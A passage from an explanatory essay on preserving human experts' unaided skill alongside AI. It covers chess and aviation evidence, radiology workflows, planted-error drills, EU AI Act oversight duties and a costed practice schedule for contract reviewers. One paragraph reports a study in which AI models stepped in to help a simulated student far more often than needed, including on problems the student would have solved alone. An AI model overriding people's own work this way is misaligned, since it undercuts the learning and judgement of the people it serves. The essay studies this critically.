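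People who often explained their thinking to the assistant, such as which threat they wanted to block, later did better alone (a correlation of 0.36). Those who often asked what to play did worse alone (−0.22), although they did better while the assistant was helping (0.375). Participants who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages later beat the comparison group by 1.8 discs per game.

Thinking aloud was unrelated to skill measured before the AI was available, so differences in initial ability are a less likely explanation. But participants chose how to talk to the assistant, so the result could still arise because people who are generally willing to think hard both explain themselves and play better.

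Li and colleagues also rewrote some messages and sent them to several AI models. The models were more likely to give the answer when a message was rewritten as a direct request for a move, and more likely to describe the state of the board when it was rewritten as a question about the previous move. A reviewer could apply this by telling the AI what seems wrong with a document, and why, before asking for its opinion.

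Letting a chatbot decide when to help seems riskier. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had AI models follow a simulated student's reasoning through problems and decide whether and when to step in. The models stepped in 90% of the time, on average after reading 18% of the student's reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Human teachers waited longer, intervened less and tended to give targeted hints rather than whole solutions, as the models did.

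The models rarely interrupted a successful student when they could first see the full attempt and its result, but they had trouble predicting who would need help. The student was a small language model, so the experiment doesn't measure human learning, but it suggests why the chess course could time its help sensibly. A chess engine can identify a critical position in advance, whereas a chatbot has no comparable signal while someone is writing a legal argument.

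### Practice for working experts

Pupils and chess-club members train to learn, but working experts have to fit practice around their jobs. Four kinds of practice might help them keep their skill, though the evidence for each is more limited than the evidence from the classroom and chess experiments.

| Practice | Skill it should protect | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual flying and simulator checks | Control of the aircraft, navigation and diagnosis | Simulator time and a higher workload | Correlations between recent practice and performance |
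| Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer | Searching and evaluating | Extra time on each case | Recommended but untested as a way to keep skill |
| Scheduled work without AI | The whole task | Slower work and perhaps more errors | Recommended but untested as a way to keep skill |
| Planted errors | Attention and readiness to object | Preparing errors and removing them safely | Short laboratory experiments |

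**Manual flying.** Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has advised pilots to limit their use of the autopilot so they can cope when it fails. A 2013 FAA safety alert is milder, encouraging airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate. The agency's 2022 circular on flightpath management recommends training in both manual flying and monitoring. Since 2019, US rules have also required airline pilots to practise certain situations by hand in a simulator, including stalls and unreliable airspeed readings, which the crew of Air France 447 faced.

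Pilots who had recently flown more approaches by hand controlled their speed better, but no long-term trial appears to have assigned pilots to different amounts of manual flying. Casner and colleagues found bigger problems with navigation than with hand control, so a pilot who switches off the autopilot but still follows the computer's route is practising hand control, the more durable skill. Simulator instructors could train navigation by turning off the route computer as well as the autopilot and introducing faults the crew hasn't rehearsed.

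A radiologist can read a scan and record an opinion before seeing the AI's marks. Chess players train with the same loop. This order should also prevent some automation bias, because the radiologist finishes searching before learning whether the AI marked anything. Li and colleagues cite research in which designs that force people to think for themselves reduced over-reliance on AI. But radiologists may still drop a correct finding when the AI disagrees, and if both miss a cancer, the AI's feedback would reinforce the mistake.

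The extra time may be modest. If comparing the two opinions takes 10 seconds, a radiologist who reads 300 scans a week spends an extra 50 minutes a week. A screening programme could still save work as the Swedish MASAI trial did, by letting the AI choose which scans need a second reader. But the first reader would record an opinion before seeing the AI's marks.

Regular days without AI make experts practise the whole task, including parts that nobody thought to put into an exercise. But the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study already did nearly half their examinations without AI. If AI use caused the drop in their unaided detection rate, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

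Practicing without AI may also harm patients. By the Polish study's figures, about one patient in 34 has an adenoma that doctors would find with AI but miss on a day without it. Practicing on old cases with known results avoids this problem. Where a task allows it, an expert can also work unaided and have the AI check the result before anyone uses it.

**Planted errors.** At many airports, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. A company could likewise add known errors to some of an AI's output. This makes errors common enough that reviewers keep looking for them, and gives quick feedback on approvals, which reviewers rarely get otherwise.

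Such practice may counter the tendency to miss rare targets. In laboratory simulations of baggage searches, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people keep detecting rare ones afterwards. Rarity had made people less willing to report a target, without reducing their ability to tell one from a harmless object. So planted errors should help a reviewer who has become too trusting, but they are unlikely to restore a lost skill.

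They also cover only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Before researchers found KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups, nobody would have known to include it. The company must also remove every planted error before the work goes out, including those reviewers missed.

### Who pays, and what the law requires

Employers skimp on this practice for much the same reason they skimp on training newcomers: they pay for it, and others get much of the benefit. Airlines face less pressure to skip it because their competitors must pay for the same mandatory simulator training. Companies that sell AI could absorb some of the cost by adding a mode that hides the AI's answer until the user has recorded their own. However, Liu and colleagues argue that today's assistants are optimised only for short-term helpfulness. A product that makes customers wait may also be hard to sell.

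Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to competent people, as the website Agent Liability EU explains. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. European law does not specify how to keep those supervisors competent.

Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act, and the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

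A separate duty on AI literacy has applied since February 2025. It originally required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and the amended Act still contains a literacy duty, according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. But a doctor who understands how an AI system works and where it tends to fail may still be unable to find a cancer that it missed.

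None of these provisions requires employers to test people's unaided skill. Technical standards could add some detail, but by October 2026 European standards bodies had published only one of the standards planned for high-risk AI, which covers quality management. Many people who supervise AI also fall outside these rules, because most AI systems that write code or draft ordinary contracts don't count as high-risk. Their employers will have to decide how much practice is worth paying for.

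### An illustrative schedule for a review team

Suppose six lawyers, each working 40 hours a week, review contracts that one AI drafts and a second AI criticises. The following schedule is an illustration that nobody has tested as a whole.

| Activity | How often | Hours per person per week |
|---|---|---|
| Note problems in a draft before seeing the AI critic's comments | Every fifth contract | 1 |
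| Write a short contract alone, then compare it with the AI's version | Weekly | 2 |
| Review a planted error, whether caught or missed | Weekly | 0.25 |
| Take a test of unaided error detection | Three hours every quarter | About 0.25 |

This takes each person 3.5 hours a week, or about 9% of their working time. For a team of six, that is 21 hours a week, or about $109,000 a year at $100 an hour. Suppose the AI makes 20 serious errors a year and the practice raises the team's catch rate from 45% to 75%. The team then catches six more errors a year, so the schedule pays for itself if each would have cost the firm more than about $18,000.

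The software should hide the critic's comments until the lawyer submits their own notes, rather than trust the lawyer not to look first. Good intentions worked poorly for the chess players, and many of Shen and Tamkin's participants used AI even when the rules forbade it. New recruits would make their own notes on every contract and do more drafting alone until they catch as many test errors as experienced colleagues do.

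For the quarterly test, each lawyer reads 24 short extracts without AI. Twelve contain one serious error each and twelve are sound, so a lawyer can't score well by objecting to everything. Someone outside the team draws the errors at random from the same pool as the planted errors, which includes past AI mistakes and newly invented kinds. Every lawyer gets different errors. Managers use the results to plan training, not to rank staff, because people who fear a test will look for ways around it.

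Twelve errors are too few to judge one person, since a lawyer who catches 75% in the long run will usually catch between 6 and 12 of them. Pooling the team's 72 errors narrows the 95% margin to about 10 percentage points either way. Planting one error per lawyer per week while AI is available gives another 78 results per quarter. The firm can then compare the team's catch rates with and without AI, ignoring differences smaller than about 14 percentage points.

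| Caught in the unaided test | Planted errors caught at work, with AI | Likely explanation | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | Skill and attention are both holding up | Keep the schedule |
| 75% | 45% | Reviewers can find errors but trust the AI too much | Have them judge more drafts before seeing its comments |
| 45% | 75% | The AI critic is making up for weak skills | Add unaided drafting before the critic fails or changes |
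| 45% | 45% | Reviewers lack the skill, and the critic isn't making up for it | Add unaided drafting and bring in a stronger second reviewer meanwhile |
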